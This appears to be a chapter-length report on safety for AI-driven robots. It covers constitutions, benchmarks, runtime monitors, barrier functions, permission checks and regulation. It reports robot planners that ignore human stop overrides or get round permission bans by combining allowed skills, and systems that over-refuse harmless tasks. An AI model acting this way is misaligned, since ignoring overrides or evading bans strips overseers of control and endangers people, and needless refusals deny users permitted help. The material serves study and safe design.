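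Taking a crutch is much the same movement as fetching an umbrella, so a robot would refuse only if it understood what a crutch is for. These models often seemed to lack that understanding, or not to use it when the question was about a robot. However, they only answered in words, without controlling a robot. Hundt and colleagues first posted the work in June 2024, and companies have since replaced the models it tested several times.

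### Rules generated from imagined accidents

One remedy is to give the model a set of written rules, which Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind call a robot constitution. A developer puts the rules in front of every request as ordinary text.

They generated most of the rules automatically. They took a photograph of a real home or office and asked a model to suggest a change that would make the scene riskier, such as adding a small child next to the robot. An image generator made the change. The model then wrote several situations to go with the new picture, good and bad instructions for each, and a rule that would prevent the bad ones. For a picture with a chainsaw on the table, one rule was never to point a running chainsaw at a living being.

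In another process, a model invents a case in which following a rule would be a mistake, rewrites the rule to cover that case, and repeats these steps. For example, Isaac Asimov's fictional first law forbids a robot to injure a human being, which would rule out surgery. The process amended the law to allow for minimising harm.

The same pictures and instructions supplied questions for a test called ASIMOV, along with others based on injury records from about 100 American hospitals and on ethical dilemmas. The model has to say whether an instruction is undesirable, or whether it breaks the constitution, and its score is the percentage of answers that agree with people's. Guessing would score about 50 per cent. The researchers also ran a reversed test, in which they told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good while still obeying its constitution. These are some of the results for Gemini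 1.5 Pro:

| Rules | Length in characters | Ordinary test | Average of ordinary and reversed tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 370 | 85.1% | 75.1% |
| A short "good person" rule, amended once | 929 | 88.8% | 75.1% |
| 32 rules drawn from science fiction, amended twice | 12,545 | 85.8% | 82.3% |
| 128 rules drawn from images, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 84.3% |

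The published headline figure is the 84.3 per cent in the last row, but most of the apparently large gain over having no rules comes from the reversed test. In the ordinary test, the longest constitution added about four points, and a much shorter one did slightly better. Even those four points may overstate the benefit, because the model without rules had to answer a vaguer question. Long rules therefore seem most useful for a model with poor judgement, which may include the small, fast models that run on the robot itself.

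Sermanet and colleagues say that people should review and edit a constitution before using it, and they consider this a main advantage over values hidden inside a model. It is an advantage only if the text is short enough to read. The longest constitution runs to roughly 50,000 words, and a care home's manager will not check all of that for rules that conflict with her own. She could check the version with 32 rules in about ten minutes.

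### Newer tests and newer models

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) presents a harder version, ASIMOV-2.0. One item comes from a hospital record of a three-year-old who had put one of his grandmother's pills in his mouth. The model has to identify the most likely injury and its severity, then predict whether telling the grandmother would reduce the danger and how severe the most likely injury would be afterwards. Five people answered each question, and the researchers dropped items on which the five disagreed too much.

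In tests by Jindal and colleagues in September 2025, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the most likely injury in an average of 92.3 per cent of written scenes. They were worse at judging whether an action was safe, with a top score of 74 per cent. They did worst when they had to apply a particular robot's limits to a picture. For example, a model might be told that its robot can lift 10 kilograms with one arm and 20 with two, and then asked to point to the objects the robot may lift. The best model broke the limits in 38.6 per cent of cases, and the worst in 75 per cent. Giving models more time to reason helped, and training them on such limits helped more.

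Models have improved a great deal since. Google published new safety results as a chart in July 2026, and Utomo (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2*, a blog post from a company that sells customer-service AI, gives the figures as text:

| Model | Following safety instructions | Human proximity (1 metre) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 47.2% | 51.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 83.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.9% | 77.1% |
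| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | 97.9% | 93.0% |

If the first column measures roughly what the pointing test did, the best models used to break a robot's limits more than a third of the time and now do so about one time in fifty. Google ran these tests on its own product, but the two rival models also scored above 90 per cent. Google's previous robot planner, released only that April, scored less than half. Anyone deploying a robot should therefore ask which version it runs, because a good score for the current version is little evidence of how a robot using the previous one will behave.

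The second column is less reassuring. If the test scenes were typical of the care home's corridor, a robot with the best model would misjudge the distance to three or four of every 50 people it met. This is one reason to add a runtime monitor, which is a separate, simpler component that overrides the robot when it nears a set limit.

Google has also introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests the whole planning process. It measures whether the planner refuses unsafe commands, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when it is unsure (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). This covers more of the five conditions than the earlier tests. But none of these newer tests repeats Hundt and colleagues' questions about religion, ethnicity or disability, so a high score doesn't show that a robot would treat people equally.

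Despite the scores, Google DeepMind tells users in *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) not to use the planner for safety-critical work, including healthcare and any setting where a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone. Utomo adds that the developer documentation requires users to keep identifiable people away from the robot until those people have been told about it and have consented, which would be hard to arrange with care home residents who have dementia.

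### Judging a scene and noticing it

The person who writes a test item has already noticed the hazard. If the item mentions a child, a pill and a grandmother's pill case, the model only has to work out that pills are dangerous to children, which is the easy part. A robot in a kitchen has to notice a small white object in a child's hand while it is doing something else.

ASIMOV-2.0 tested how well models recognise risks in text and in generated videos of five to ten seconds. Claude Opus 4.1 was 27 per cent less accurate with video than with text, and GPT-5 was 40 per cent less accurate, though Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell much less. Models also had to identify the last moment when a robot could have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro was within half a second of the human answer in 56 per cent of the videos. An error of half a second can matter, because a falling pan drops about 1.2 metres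 in that time.

Real scenes are probably harder still. The researchers kept only realistic-looking videos for which people largely agreed on when to intervene. This makes the scoring fair, but it excludes the confusing cases in which a robot most needs good judgement. Each clip also builds up to a possible injury within seconds, whereas a robot may work for a month before anything goes wrong.

### Norms that differ from one home to the next

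When Sermanet and colleagues connected their system to live video, it correctly allowed a knife to cut a banana and objected when a hand was on the board instead. It also objected to cutting an egg, because its constitution prohibited harming living things. The researchers did not count this as an error, since some people think eating eggs is wrong. A robot cook in a vegan household might be right to object, but most families would not want one that did.

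For this reason the researchers don't recommend one constitution for everybody. They suggest that a factory might want its robots to freeze when people are near, whereas a hospital needs robots that can work among patients. The care home could add its own rules about hot drinks and bedrooms. But it could learn little from the test scores about how well the robot follows those rules, because the scoring is based on the answers most people gave to scenes written by someone else. The home would have to test its rules with its own examples.

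*Bio-inspired cognitive robotics vs. embodied AI for socially acceptable, civilized robots* (2026), an opinion article from the Italian Institute of Technology, makes the broader objection that today's large AI models are amoral by design, because they lack a body and a history of growing up among people, and that adding values afterwards is unreliable. This resembles Weizenbaum's view that judgement draws on having lived as a person. The article offers no data, and a robot doesn't need wisdom to refuse to put a toy on a stove. The objection is more convincing for orders on which decent people disagree, though a robot can at least ask someone about those.

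### A robot that refuses too much

The same live system also once blocked anyone from cutting a banana because it classed the banana as fragile. A carer would soon stop using a robot that did this, however safe it was.

Safety scores can hide unnecessary refusals. In the pointing test of ASIMOV-2.0, a model commits a violation if it points to a forbidden object, so a model that never pointed to anything would commit none. The first ASIMOV test is better in this respect because it also counts wrong refusals as errors. But it gives similar weight to harmful and harmless instructions, while nearly all orders in ordinary life are harmless.

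Suppose a robot in the care home receives 200 orders a day, two of them inappropriate, and judges 90 per cent of each kind correctly. It will usually catch both bad orders, but will also refuse about 20 good ones, so roughly 11 of every 12 refusals will be mistakes. At 98 per cent accuracy, two refusals in three will still be mistakes. Staff who know that most refusals are mistakes will learn to override them, and will probably override the correct ones too.

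A robot that asks a carer when it is unsure is safer than one that guesses, and Parada presents asking as a skill worth testing. But twenty questions a day at a minute each would use up a third of the hour that the tray robot was meant to save. The home can reduce the number of questions by giving the robot fewer kinds of order to judge, for example by having it only carry covered trays along one corridor.

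### Who is entitled to give the order?

The newer tests cover the fourth condition, social role, the least. Briggs and Scheutz wrote two rules for it. A supervisor can give the robot ordinary orders, but only an administrator can give certain reserved ones. In another demonstration, the robot refused a speaker who lacked the right role. The rules assume that the robot knows who is speaking.

A robot in a care home often won't know whether the person giving an instruction is entitled to give it. It won't recognise an agency nurse on her first shift, who is entitled to give orders, but it will be familiar with a resident's son who visits every day and isn't. Recognising faces or voices would help with regulars, but it would mean collecting biometric data from everyone who walks in. A staff badge or code is simpler, but people lend those to each other. People can also get round a robot's judgement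 on purpose, for instance by lying about who they are or what is happening.

*ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots after they are installed, points out that ASIMOV-Agentic doesn't address what a particular robot is authorised to do at a particular site. A general test could hardly do so, because that depends on the home's rules and staff list. Somebody has to give the robot that information and update it when a carer leaves.

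Even with a perfect staff list, a robot couldn't always tell whether to obey, because a person may be entitled to give one order but not another. A resident can send away her own lunch, but not her neighbour's. If she has dementia and sends her own lunch away because she has forgotten that she hasn't eaten, a carer would offer it again in ten minutes, but a robot that simply obeyed her would leave her hungry. The manager could have the robot take orders only from staff, apart from the order to stop, which anyone can already give. A resident who wanted something from the robot would then have to ask a carer first.

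## Can limits be enforced whatever the robot's AI decides?

Even if the care home's robot takes orders only from staff, its AI will sometimes misjudge an order or carry out a harmless one dangerously. Engineers therefore put some limits in a part of the robot that is separate from the AI and can block a movement regardless of why the AI chose it.

The alternative is to train the AI to be safe, for example by penalising every collision during training. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) object in *VLSA* that this makes safety a soft goal, traded off against others, and relies on the model behaving as well in new conditions as it did in training. A model that has learned to steer round people who are standing or walking may not steer round a resident who has slipped and is sitting on the floor.

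### A monitor and a simple backup

In May 2016 a student pilot passed out while turning an F-16 fighter over Arizona, and the jet dived more than 9,000 feet in less than ten seconds. His instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. At the third shout, an automatic system rolled the wings level and pulled the jet up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses this case to explain runtime monitors. The system could intervene without detecting that the pilot was unconscious, because it only had to calculate that the jet was about to hit the ground.

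In a robot, the AI takes the pilot's place. The usual arrangement, called Simplex, also has a runtime monitor and a simple backup controller that engineers have verified (checked thoroughly against its requirements). The AI controls the robot while the monitor repeatedly checks the robot's position and speed. If the robot is about to reach a state from which the backup couldn't save it, the monitor switches control to the backup.

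The monitor has to act before anything has gone wrong. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't hit anything yet but can no longer stop in time. *Certified Control* (2021) uses the term "recovery region" for the states from which the backup can always keep the system safe, and the monitor switches to the backup at the edge of that region.

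*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the backup doesn't have to do the robot's job. The tray robot's backup needs to brake and keep the tray level, but it doesn't need to find the dining room, which keeps it simple enough to verify. A maker can also update the AI without verifying the monitor and backup again, which is useful when the AI changes every few months. Hobbs and colleagues still want some confidence in the main controller. If the AI drove at people all day, the monitor might prevent every collision, but the robot wouldn't deliver any meals.

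Handing control back is harder. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) note in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that the backup traditionally never returns control to the AI. A tray robot would wait in the corridor until somebody restarted it. If the AI got control back immediately, it might make the same mistake again, so Phan and colleagues also retrain it after it makes an unsafe choice.

### How a control barrier function slows a robot

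A control barrier function is a gentler method, which adjusts the AI's commands instead of replacing them. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, set out the mathematics. The engineer first chooses a function h of the robot's state x, which includes its position. The safe set contains every state in which h is zero or more:

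C = {x : h(x) ≥ 0}

The robot then has to obey a condition on how fast h changes:

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

Here α is a function that is zero when h is zero and increases with h. The condition lets h fall quickly while the robot is far from the edge of the safe set, more slowly as it gets closer, and not at all once it reaches the edge. A robot that starts in the safe set and always obeys the condition therefore never leaves it.

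Suppose the robot is moving straight towards a person who is standing still, and the engineer wants it to stay at least 0.5 metres away. If d is the distance between them, then h = d − 0.5. The distance shrinks at the robot's speed v, so dh/dt = −v. If α simply multiplies h by a constant k, the condition becomes:

−v ≥ −k(d − 0.5)

v ≤ k(d − 0.5)

The robot's speed must not exceed the constant times the distance beyond the minimum. With a constant of 1 per second and a minimum of 0.5 metres, the robot may move at up to 1 metre per second when 1.5 metres away and up to 0.3 metres per second when 0.8 metres away. At 0.5 metres it may not come any closer.

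At each step, software finds the permitted command closest to the one the AI gave. At a distance of 0.8 metres, for example, it leaves a command of 0.2 metres per second unchanged but reduces a command of 1 metre per second to 0.3. Safety is a hard constraint here, so the software lowers the speed whenever the two conflict.

The simple formula ignores some things that matter in a corridor, such as walls. If the person is walking towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second from 1.5 metres away, the robot's permitted speed is 1 − 1.6 = −0.6 metres per second, so it has to back away at 0.6 metres per second. It can't do that if there is a wall behind it.

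The robot must also be able to brake hard enough. If it is moving at 1 metre per second and can slow by only 0.4 metres per second each second, it needs 1.25 metres to stop and ends up 0.25 metres from the person. The engineer would have to choose a smaller constant, so that the robot slows down earlier.

Measurement errors have a similar effect. If the sensor overestimates every distance by 0.2 metres, the robot stops 0.3 metres away instead of 0.5. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) shows that a barrier function can still keep a disturbed system within a larger set around the safe one. The engineer therefore has to add a margin, which requires knowing roughly how large the errors can be.

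### Collisions despite a proof

Hu and colleagues added a barrier function to a vision-language-action model that controls a robot arm. A second AI model identifies the most dangerous obstacle in the scene, such as a red milk carton. Other software locates the obstacle and places one imaginary egg shape around it and another around the robot's hand. The barrier function keeps the two shapes apart.

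The system was tested in 1,600 simulated runs with everyday objects in the way. It raised the share of runs without a collision from 17.1 to 68.9 per cent when the arm could move freely, and from 18.7 to 77.9 per cent when the hand could move but not rotate. The arm also completed more of its tasks, partly because it knocked over fewer things in front of the object it had to pick up.

That is a large improvement, but with free movement the arm still hit something in about three runs out of ten, even though Hu and colleagues had proved that the hand would never hit the obstacle. The proof assumes that the software has found the right obstacle and that the egg shape covers all of it, but sometimes the AI named the wrong object or the software misjudged its position or size. The filter also protected only the hand, so another part of the arm could hit something. Avoiding an obstacle sometimes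 left the arm higher than it had usually been in training, and the AI could then behave erratically and fail to finish the task.

The test also gives little evidence of how the system would perform near people, because the obstacles didn't move around the way people do. Hu and colleagues also tried the system on a real robot arm, but they describe the results only as consistent with the simulation.

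A filter that depends on one AI model to correct another is not fully outside the AI. A tray robot can avoid this dependence by using a laser scanner to keep half a metre from everything, without identifying anything. But an arm has to get closer than that to pick up a bowl, so something has to tell the bowl from the milk carton.

### Boundaries, caps and permissions

A geographic boundary is simpler. Software compares the robot's position with a map and stops the robot crossing a line. This would keep the tray robot out of bedrooms even if the AI accepted an order to enter one, and it could have kept Haidilao's robot away from the tables. A boundary can also change during the day, as when California officials order robotaxis out of an emergency area.

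Boundaries fail when the robot is wrong about where it is, or when the map is out of date. Waymo's cars drove into construction zones on freeways they were allowed to use. A boundary that kept them off freeways entirely would have helped, but one drawn around known construction zones before those roadworks began would not. Boundaries also don't limit what the robot does inside them.

Caps on speed and force prevent hard blows. *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026) reports engineers as saying that the robot was functioning "as intended". If so, a system that looked only for faults would have found none, but a rule that slowed the legs whenever someone was within reach might have helped. Capping motor force alone would not have been enough, because a leg already swinging carries energy. A 5-kilogram leg moving at 2 metres per second has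 about as much energy as a litre of water dropped from a metre. Slowing the leg to half a metre per second would reduce its energy to a sixteenth of that.

A robot limited to low speed and force can still pour hot tea into someone's lap. A low force limit also rules out some useful work, such as holding up a resident who is falling.

A deployer can limit what a robot does by marking each skill as allowed, forbidden or subject to approval. Software checks these permissions before the robot acts. *EmbodiedGovBench* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a kitchen robot that has to move a mug to the dining table. The robot is able to open a cabinet, but it needs a supervisor's approval first because the cabinet contains fragile things. If the robot can't see the mug, a planner designed only to finish the task would open the cabinet to look. The permission check blocks that, so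 the robot has to ask for approval, look from another angle or report that the mug is missing.

A permission controls which skills a robot can use, but not what it uses them for. A robot allowed to pick up small objects can pick up a spoon, a resident's wedding ring or somebody else's pills. The AI may also get round a ban by combining permitted skills. For example, a robot banned from opening a cabinet could grip the handle and then move backwards. If one network turns any sentence into movement, there may be no separate skill to switch off, so the software has to check the planner's instructions instead.

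### A test of whether robots stay within their permissions

*EmbodiedGovBench*, published in April 2026, is a test of how well people can control a robot. It has seven dimensions, shown here with an example for the tray robot:

| Dimension | Example |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised use of skills | Does it open a bedroom door without permission? |
| Changing conditions | Does it notice that its scanner is getting worse? |
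| Recovery | After a failed grip, does it retry safely or call a carer? |
| Moving rules elsewhere | Do rules written for one home still work in another? |
| Upgrades | Does it check its permissions again after an update? |
| Human override | How quickly does it obey a carer who intervenes? |
| Records | Does its log show who authorised each action? |

Each scenario starts with an ordinary task, then something changes, such as a permission, a sensor or the software version. Software compares the robot's log with what the rules required, so a robot that finishes its task can still fail by breaking a rule. A score from 0 to 1 combines measures such as the share of unauthorised actions, the delay before the robot obeys a person, and the completeness of the log.

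Qin and colleagues report results from a household simulator but none from a real robot. They ran 125 scenarios with four planners, two of which imitate published designs:

| Planner | Control score | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Aims only to finish the task | 0.58 | 89.6% |
| Writes its own code | 0.64 | 88.0% |
| Chooses actions it is likely to manage | 0.72 | 89.6% |
| Aims to finish, but with permission checks and monitoring | 0.94 | 69.6% |

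The first three planners completed tasks about equally often, so a test of capability alone would hardly distinguish them. The fourth never used an unauthorised skill in the scenarios about permissions, but its completion rate was 20 percentage points lower than the first planner's. Nearly half of that gap comes from the 25 scenarios in which a person intervened. When somebody tells a robot to stop, an unfinished task may be the right result, so the checks are probably less of a hindrance than they appear.

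The scores are less useful for choosing a robot. Qin and colleagues wrote both the rules and the planner that follows them best, and they acknowledge that nobody has shown that a high score predicts fewer problems in real use. The scenarios didn't test moving rules elsewhere, and the recovery part was too easy, since all four planners scored nearly full marks. The paper also gives the planner that writes code a bypass rate of about 30 per cent in one place and a bypass figure of 0.92 in another, which are hard to reconcile.

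### Stop controls that anyone can use

In the scenarios about human override, two of the four planners never detected that a person had intervened, and the code-writing planner complied with the override only 40 per cent of the time. None of the three had been designed to handle an override, but the result still shows why a stop button should act directly on the motors or the backup controller, not just send the AI a message. A robot can also listen for the word "stop", but speech recognition may fail in a noisy dining room, so this can't replace the button.

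A stop control lets people limit the harm from any problem they notice, including ones no engineer foresaw, but they have to find the control in time. A large button like the tray robot's would have helped the Haidilao employee who was trying to reach the control app, although she would still have had to get near the robot's moving arms. A second button on the wall or on a staff member's belt would solve that. Visitors and children may press these buttons for fun, which is annoying but much safer than making the buttons hard to find.

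### Remote operators and the San Francisco blackout

A remote operator can help when a robot meets something it doesn't understand. California now sets standards for robotaxi companies' remote staff, and its DMV requires the companies to answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds. Remote help fails when many robots need it at once.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes send staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and waiting cars added to the congestion. The company then paused its service.

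If ten operators each need 30 seconds per request, together they can answer 20 a minute. If cars send 40 a minute, 200 cars will be waiting after ten minutes, and the last will wait another ten minutes. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that Waymo's trouble was an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software, and that the company should have suspended service as soon as the trouble began.

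More staff would not have solved everything. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also knocked out mobile networks, and a car that can't reach an operator can't get an answer. Some robotaxis were blocking others, according to Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, so operators who dealt with each car separately might not have been able to clear the jam. Waymo's remedy was partly to give its cars more information about outages so that they could decide more for themselves, which shortens the queue for operators but also removes human judgment from some decisions.

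### Finding a safe state to fall back to

A robot needs something safe to do when it reaches any of these limits. Hobbs and colleagues note that a ground vehicle can usually stop, but an aeroplane can't stop in the air and may have to circle instead. A walking robot may fall if it stops suddenly, so it needs a backup that can keep it balanced.

A state that is safe for one robot may not be safe for a whole fleet or in every situation. A single stopped robotaxi is a nuisance, but hundreds stopped after an earthquake could block fire engines. Even for one car, choosing the best fallback can require understanding what has just happened. According to Fortune (2024), the Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian in 2023 had detected her and stopped, but it then pulled over because it had classified the crash as a side impact.

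This is a problem for the whole approach, because the backup can be trusted only while it is simple, and a backup that has to work out whether someone is under the car is not simple. A deployer can avoid some of the difficulty by choosing tasks with an easy fallback, such as carrying trays rather than helping residents out of chairs.

### What a limit can and cannot express

To enforce a limit, a monitor has to measure something and compare it with a number or a list. It can do this for place, speed, force and hours of work, and also for the tool if each tool carries an electronic tag that the arm can read. A deployer can therefore enforce "no bedrooms", "no faster than half a metre per second" and "no blades", whatever the AI decides, as long as the sensors, brakes and fallback work.

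Some rules about meaning can become limits of this kind. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes RoboGuard, which uses a language model to turn written safety rules into formal logic that software can check. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) mentions work by Brunke and colleagues that applies barrier functions to semantic safety. A rule against carrying water over a laptop, for example, could become a forbidden space above the laptop. The filter would reliably enforce that limit, but an AI model would first have to recognise the water and the laptop, so the rule would still depend on what an AI decides.

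Humiliation is much harder to express as a limit. A resident who can't use his hands may be grateful when a robot lifts a spoon to his mouth, while a man who can feed himself may feel treated like a baby, even though the place, speed, force and tool are identical. The home can forbid the robot to feed anyone, as its manager did, but that also denies help to the resident who would have liked it.

Limits on deception have the same problem. Software could block the sentence "I love you", but a robot seal that wriggles when someone strokes it may still persuade a resident that it loves them. Removing the wriggle would prevent this, but it would also take away a harmless pleasure from residents who know that the seal is a machine.

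If a carer records that a resident doesn't consent to having the robot in her room, a boundary can keep it out. But the boundary enforces only what the carer recorded, and can't detect whether a resident has changed her mind or agreed to let the robot in only because she didn't want to be a nuisance.

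## What should the law restrict when one robot can do many tasks?

In a care home, a manager can list the jobs the robot may do, and carers can record which residents agree to it. A family that buys a humanoid robot has only itself to do this, so most of the limits on the robot will come from its maker or the law.

Product-safety law usually starts from a product's intended use. That is easy to define for a washing machine, but a humanoid robot has no single use. If the maker writes "household tasks", nobody can test the robot for all of them. A list of specific chores may be outdated as soon as the next software update adds another.

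Suppose a family buys a humanoid robot to do its laundry. A year later, the maker sends out an update that also lets the robot lift people, and the grandmother asks it to help her out of her armchair. The robot's body has not changed, but the worst thing it is likely to do has gone from tearing a shirt to breaking her hip. Laws and proposals differ a good deal over whether anyone would have had to check the robot before she asked.

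### Home robots on sale and in trials

The robot maker 1X began taking orders for its NEO humanoid in October 2025, for $20,000 or $499 a month, and planned the first deliveries for 2026. It advertises NEO for laundry, tidying and similar chores. The company says NEO can lift about 70 kilograms, as much as many adults weigh, but it has reportedly ruled out having the robot handle anything hot, heavy or sharp.

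When NEO doesn't know a chore, its owner can book a session in which a 1X employee steers it remotely and sees through its cameras. 1X says the owner has to approve the session and can keep the robot out of certain rooms. Remote control makes the robot's intended use even harder to define, because an employee can make it do jobs its AI has never learned. When a Wall Street Journal reporter tried NEO in 2025, a person steered it through every chore, and it took five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher. It may be much better now.

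*The Robot in Your Living Room Has No Rulebook* (Ingold, 2026) describes two rivals. Figure AI put its Figure 03 into real homes for early testing in late 2025, with foam padding on its limbs and touch sensors that detect a force of three grams. Unitree sells the R1 for $4,900, and Ingold calls it the easiest humanoid for the public to buy. But the basic R1 has no working fingers, and Unitree warns buyers of its humanoids to keep a safe distance, so it is unclear which household jobs the R1 is for.

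Ingold gives prices and shipping dates for such robots, but no figures for how often they fail, hurt someone or need a person to take over in homes. Liu (2026) notes in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* that there is still little direct data on the deployment of general-purpose robots.

The number of robots is growing quickly. China produced more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026 and expects to pass 100,000 for the year, according to an official quoted in Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026). Market analysts counted fewer than 25,000 shipments in the same six months, so either the two counts define humanoids differently or many of the robots had not yet reached a buyer.

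### How EU law depends on the stated purpose

The EU's AI Act regulates most AI systems by their intended purpose, meaning the use the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. Including advertising is useful for humanoids, because if a company advertises that its robot will look after customers' parents, that use counts even if the manual mentions only laundry.

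The Act bans some uses of AI. Nobody may use it to manipulate people, or to exploit their age or disability, in ways likely to cause significant harm, and employers and schools generally may not use it to read emotions. In December 2026 the bans expanded to cover tools that make fake nude images of real people. In *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act*, Caroli (2026) traces this change to a wave of images made with the chatbot Grok. None of these bans prevents robots from doing any household task, though the ban on exploiting disability might apply to a companion robot that pressed a confused owner to keep buying upgrades.

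The EU's AI Act allows high-risk uses, but the provider has to manage the risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes recruitment and emotion recognition, but not laundry. An AI system can also be high-risk if it performs a safety function in a product that other EU laws already regulate. This was the part of the Act most likely to apply to robots.

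An amendment in July 2026 changed that. Lawmakers thought that the AI Act might overlap with the Machinery Regulation, a separate law on the safety of machines, and moved machinery to a list of sectors with their own rules, as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* explains. According to EUROGIP, a French body concerned with workplace risks, the Act's technical duties for high-risk AI therefore no longer apply to machinery. The European Commission can write similar duties into the Machinery Regulation instead, according to a note from Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy (2026). The main dates are now as follows:

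| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The AI Act's original bans |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the rest of the AI Act, including a duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI unless this is obvious |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI tools for fake nude images and child sexual abuse material |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment |
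| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in other regulated products |

Industry argued for the change on the grounds that machinery makers already face heavy regulation and would have had to pay for the same checks twice. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* objects that the Commission has until August 2028 to fill the gap. Its hypothetical example is a forklift whose AI brake fails to recognise a person and leaves no record of why.

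The gap is smaller than that example suggests. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Machinery Regulation requires companies to keep data on a machine's safety-related decisions for a year. A company that does this also meets the AI Act's six-month minimum, though Perlo and colleagues think the two requirements contradict each other. The Regulation still lacks the Act's duties on matters such as training data and bias.

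The most important provision for humanoids in the EU's Machinery Regulation is that a machine that can change its own behaviour must not "perform actions beyond its defined task and movement space". This comes close to making an operational design domain legally binding. It restricts a great deal if the maker defines the task as laundry, but hardly anything if the maker defines it as help around the house. Most makers may certify their own machines, although Perlo and colleagues write that outside assessors test whether machines comply. An outside check is compulsory only for certain types, including machines that rely on self-evolving AI for a safety function.

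If the laundry robot's task were defined narrowly, its maker would have to assess the dangers of lifting before offering the update, but under a broad definition it could argue that lifting had always been part of the task. The Regulation also requires a new assessment after some changes that create a new hazard, but only if the manufacturer had not foreseen or planned those changes. It excludes many household appliances, so a maker might claim that a laundry robot is one. If the company advertised the update for people who can't stand up by themselves, medical device law would probably apply, as it does to patient hoists. How well the law protected the grandmother would therefore depend partly on how the company described its product.

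### China's plan to limit emotional dependence

China is considering limits on how a humanoid behaves towards people, whatever job it is doing. On 2 December 2026 its Ministry of Industry and Information Technology announced a plan for a mandatory national standard on the ethical design of humanoids. 周 and 张 (2026), in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua, list what the standard would require:

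- The robot keeps indicating that it is a robot for as long as it is switched on.
- It limits excessive emotional companionship and does not lead users into emotional dependence.
- The user actively confirms any intimate physical contact.
- The user can turn off the robot's emotional mode with one press.
- The robot protects privacy automatically in private settings and stores biometric data in encrypted form.
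- Each robot has a unique code that nobody can alter.

The ministry has published a plan to write this standard, but unwire.hk's *中國擬訂人形機械人倫理標準 限制過度情感陪伴* (2026) says the standard is neither final nor in force. The public can comment from 3 to 9 December. ABC Color's *China prepara límites al "acompañamiento emocional excesivo" de robots humanoides* (2026) reports that drafting is due to take 18 months. If Chinese factories kept up the output expected for 2026, they would make another 150,000 humanoids in that time.

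The plan comes closer than EU or American law to acting on the Sparrows' objection to imitation affection, but that objection is hard to turn into a rule. Somebody has to decide how much companionship is excessive, and an hour's conversation a day may be too much for a child but not for a widower who sees nobody else. The standard would cover only humanoids, so it would not apply to Paro, the robot seal, however attached a resident became to it. A one-press switch helps a user who notices that she is becoming too attached, but someone with dementia may not notice.

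ABC Color lists UBTech, Unitree and AgiBot among the participants, so robot makers will help write the definitions. These companies know what is practical, but they also have products to sell. In June 2026 UBTech launched lifelike, silicone-skinned companions that can recognise and reproduce more than 20 emotional states, with premium versions priced at about $137,000, according to Eastern Eye's *No romance without consent* (2026). The article also reports that the ministry wants basic companionship to remain available without extra payment, so officials don't seem to regard all robot companionship as harmful.

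If being lifted counts as intimate contact, the grandmother would have to confirm that she wanted the laundry robot to pick her up. Her consent wouldn't show that the robot could hold her. That would fall under a separate standard on mechanical safety, one of eight others the ministry proposed the same day. The reported plan for the ethics standard doesn't require makers to seek approval before adding an ability.

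From 29 December, China will require licences to export certain legged robots because of their possible military uses, according to Global Times. The rule limits who can buy these robots but doesn't restrict what they may do in Chinese homes.

### Who is responsible in the United States

No single American agency is responsible for home robots. Ingold imagines a compliance officer who has to find out which rules apply to one, and who would have to consult at least these bodies:

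| Body | What it can act on | Main gap for home robots |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer Product Safety Commission | Dangerous consumer products | No mandatory standard for home robots with AI |
| Federal Trade Commission | Misleading claims, and data collected from children under 13 | Little say over physical design |
| Occupational Safety and Health Administration | Dangers to workers, such as a paid carer | The family itself |
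| Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Medical devices, including powered patient lifts | Robots sold for other purposes |
| States | Privacy, biometric data and some uses of AI | Rules differ from state to state |

The Consumer Product Safety Commission has the broadest authority over the robot's safety, but its methods suit products that change little after they leave the factory. According to Ingold, the commission acknowledges that testing before sale is not enough for products that keep learning in the customer's home.

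Privacy rules restrict the robot more tightly, though lawmakers wrote them with apps and websites in mind. The Illinois law behind the lawsuits against Coco and Serve sets damages of $1,000 to $5,000 per violation. If a home robot scanned the faces of six dinner guests without their written consent, its maker could owe $6,000 to $30,000. A company also needs a parent's permission to collect data from young children, but its robot can't always tell a child's face from an adult's.

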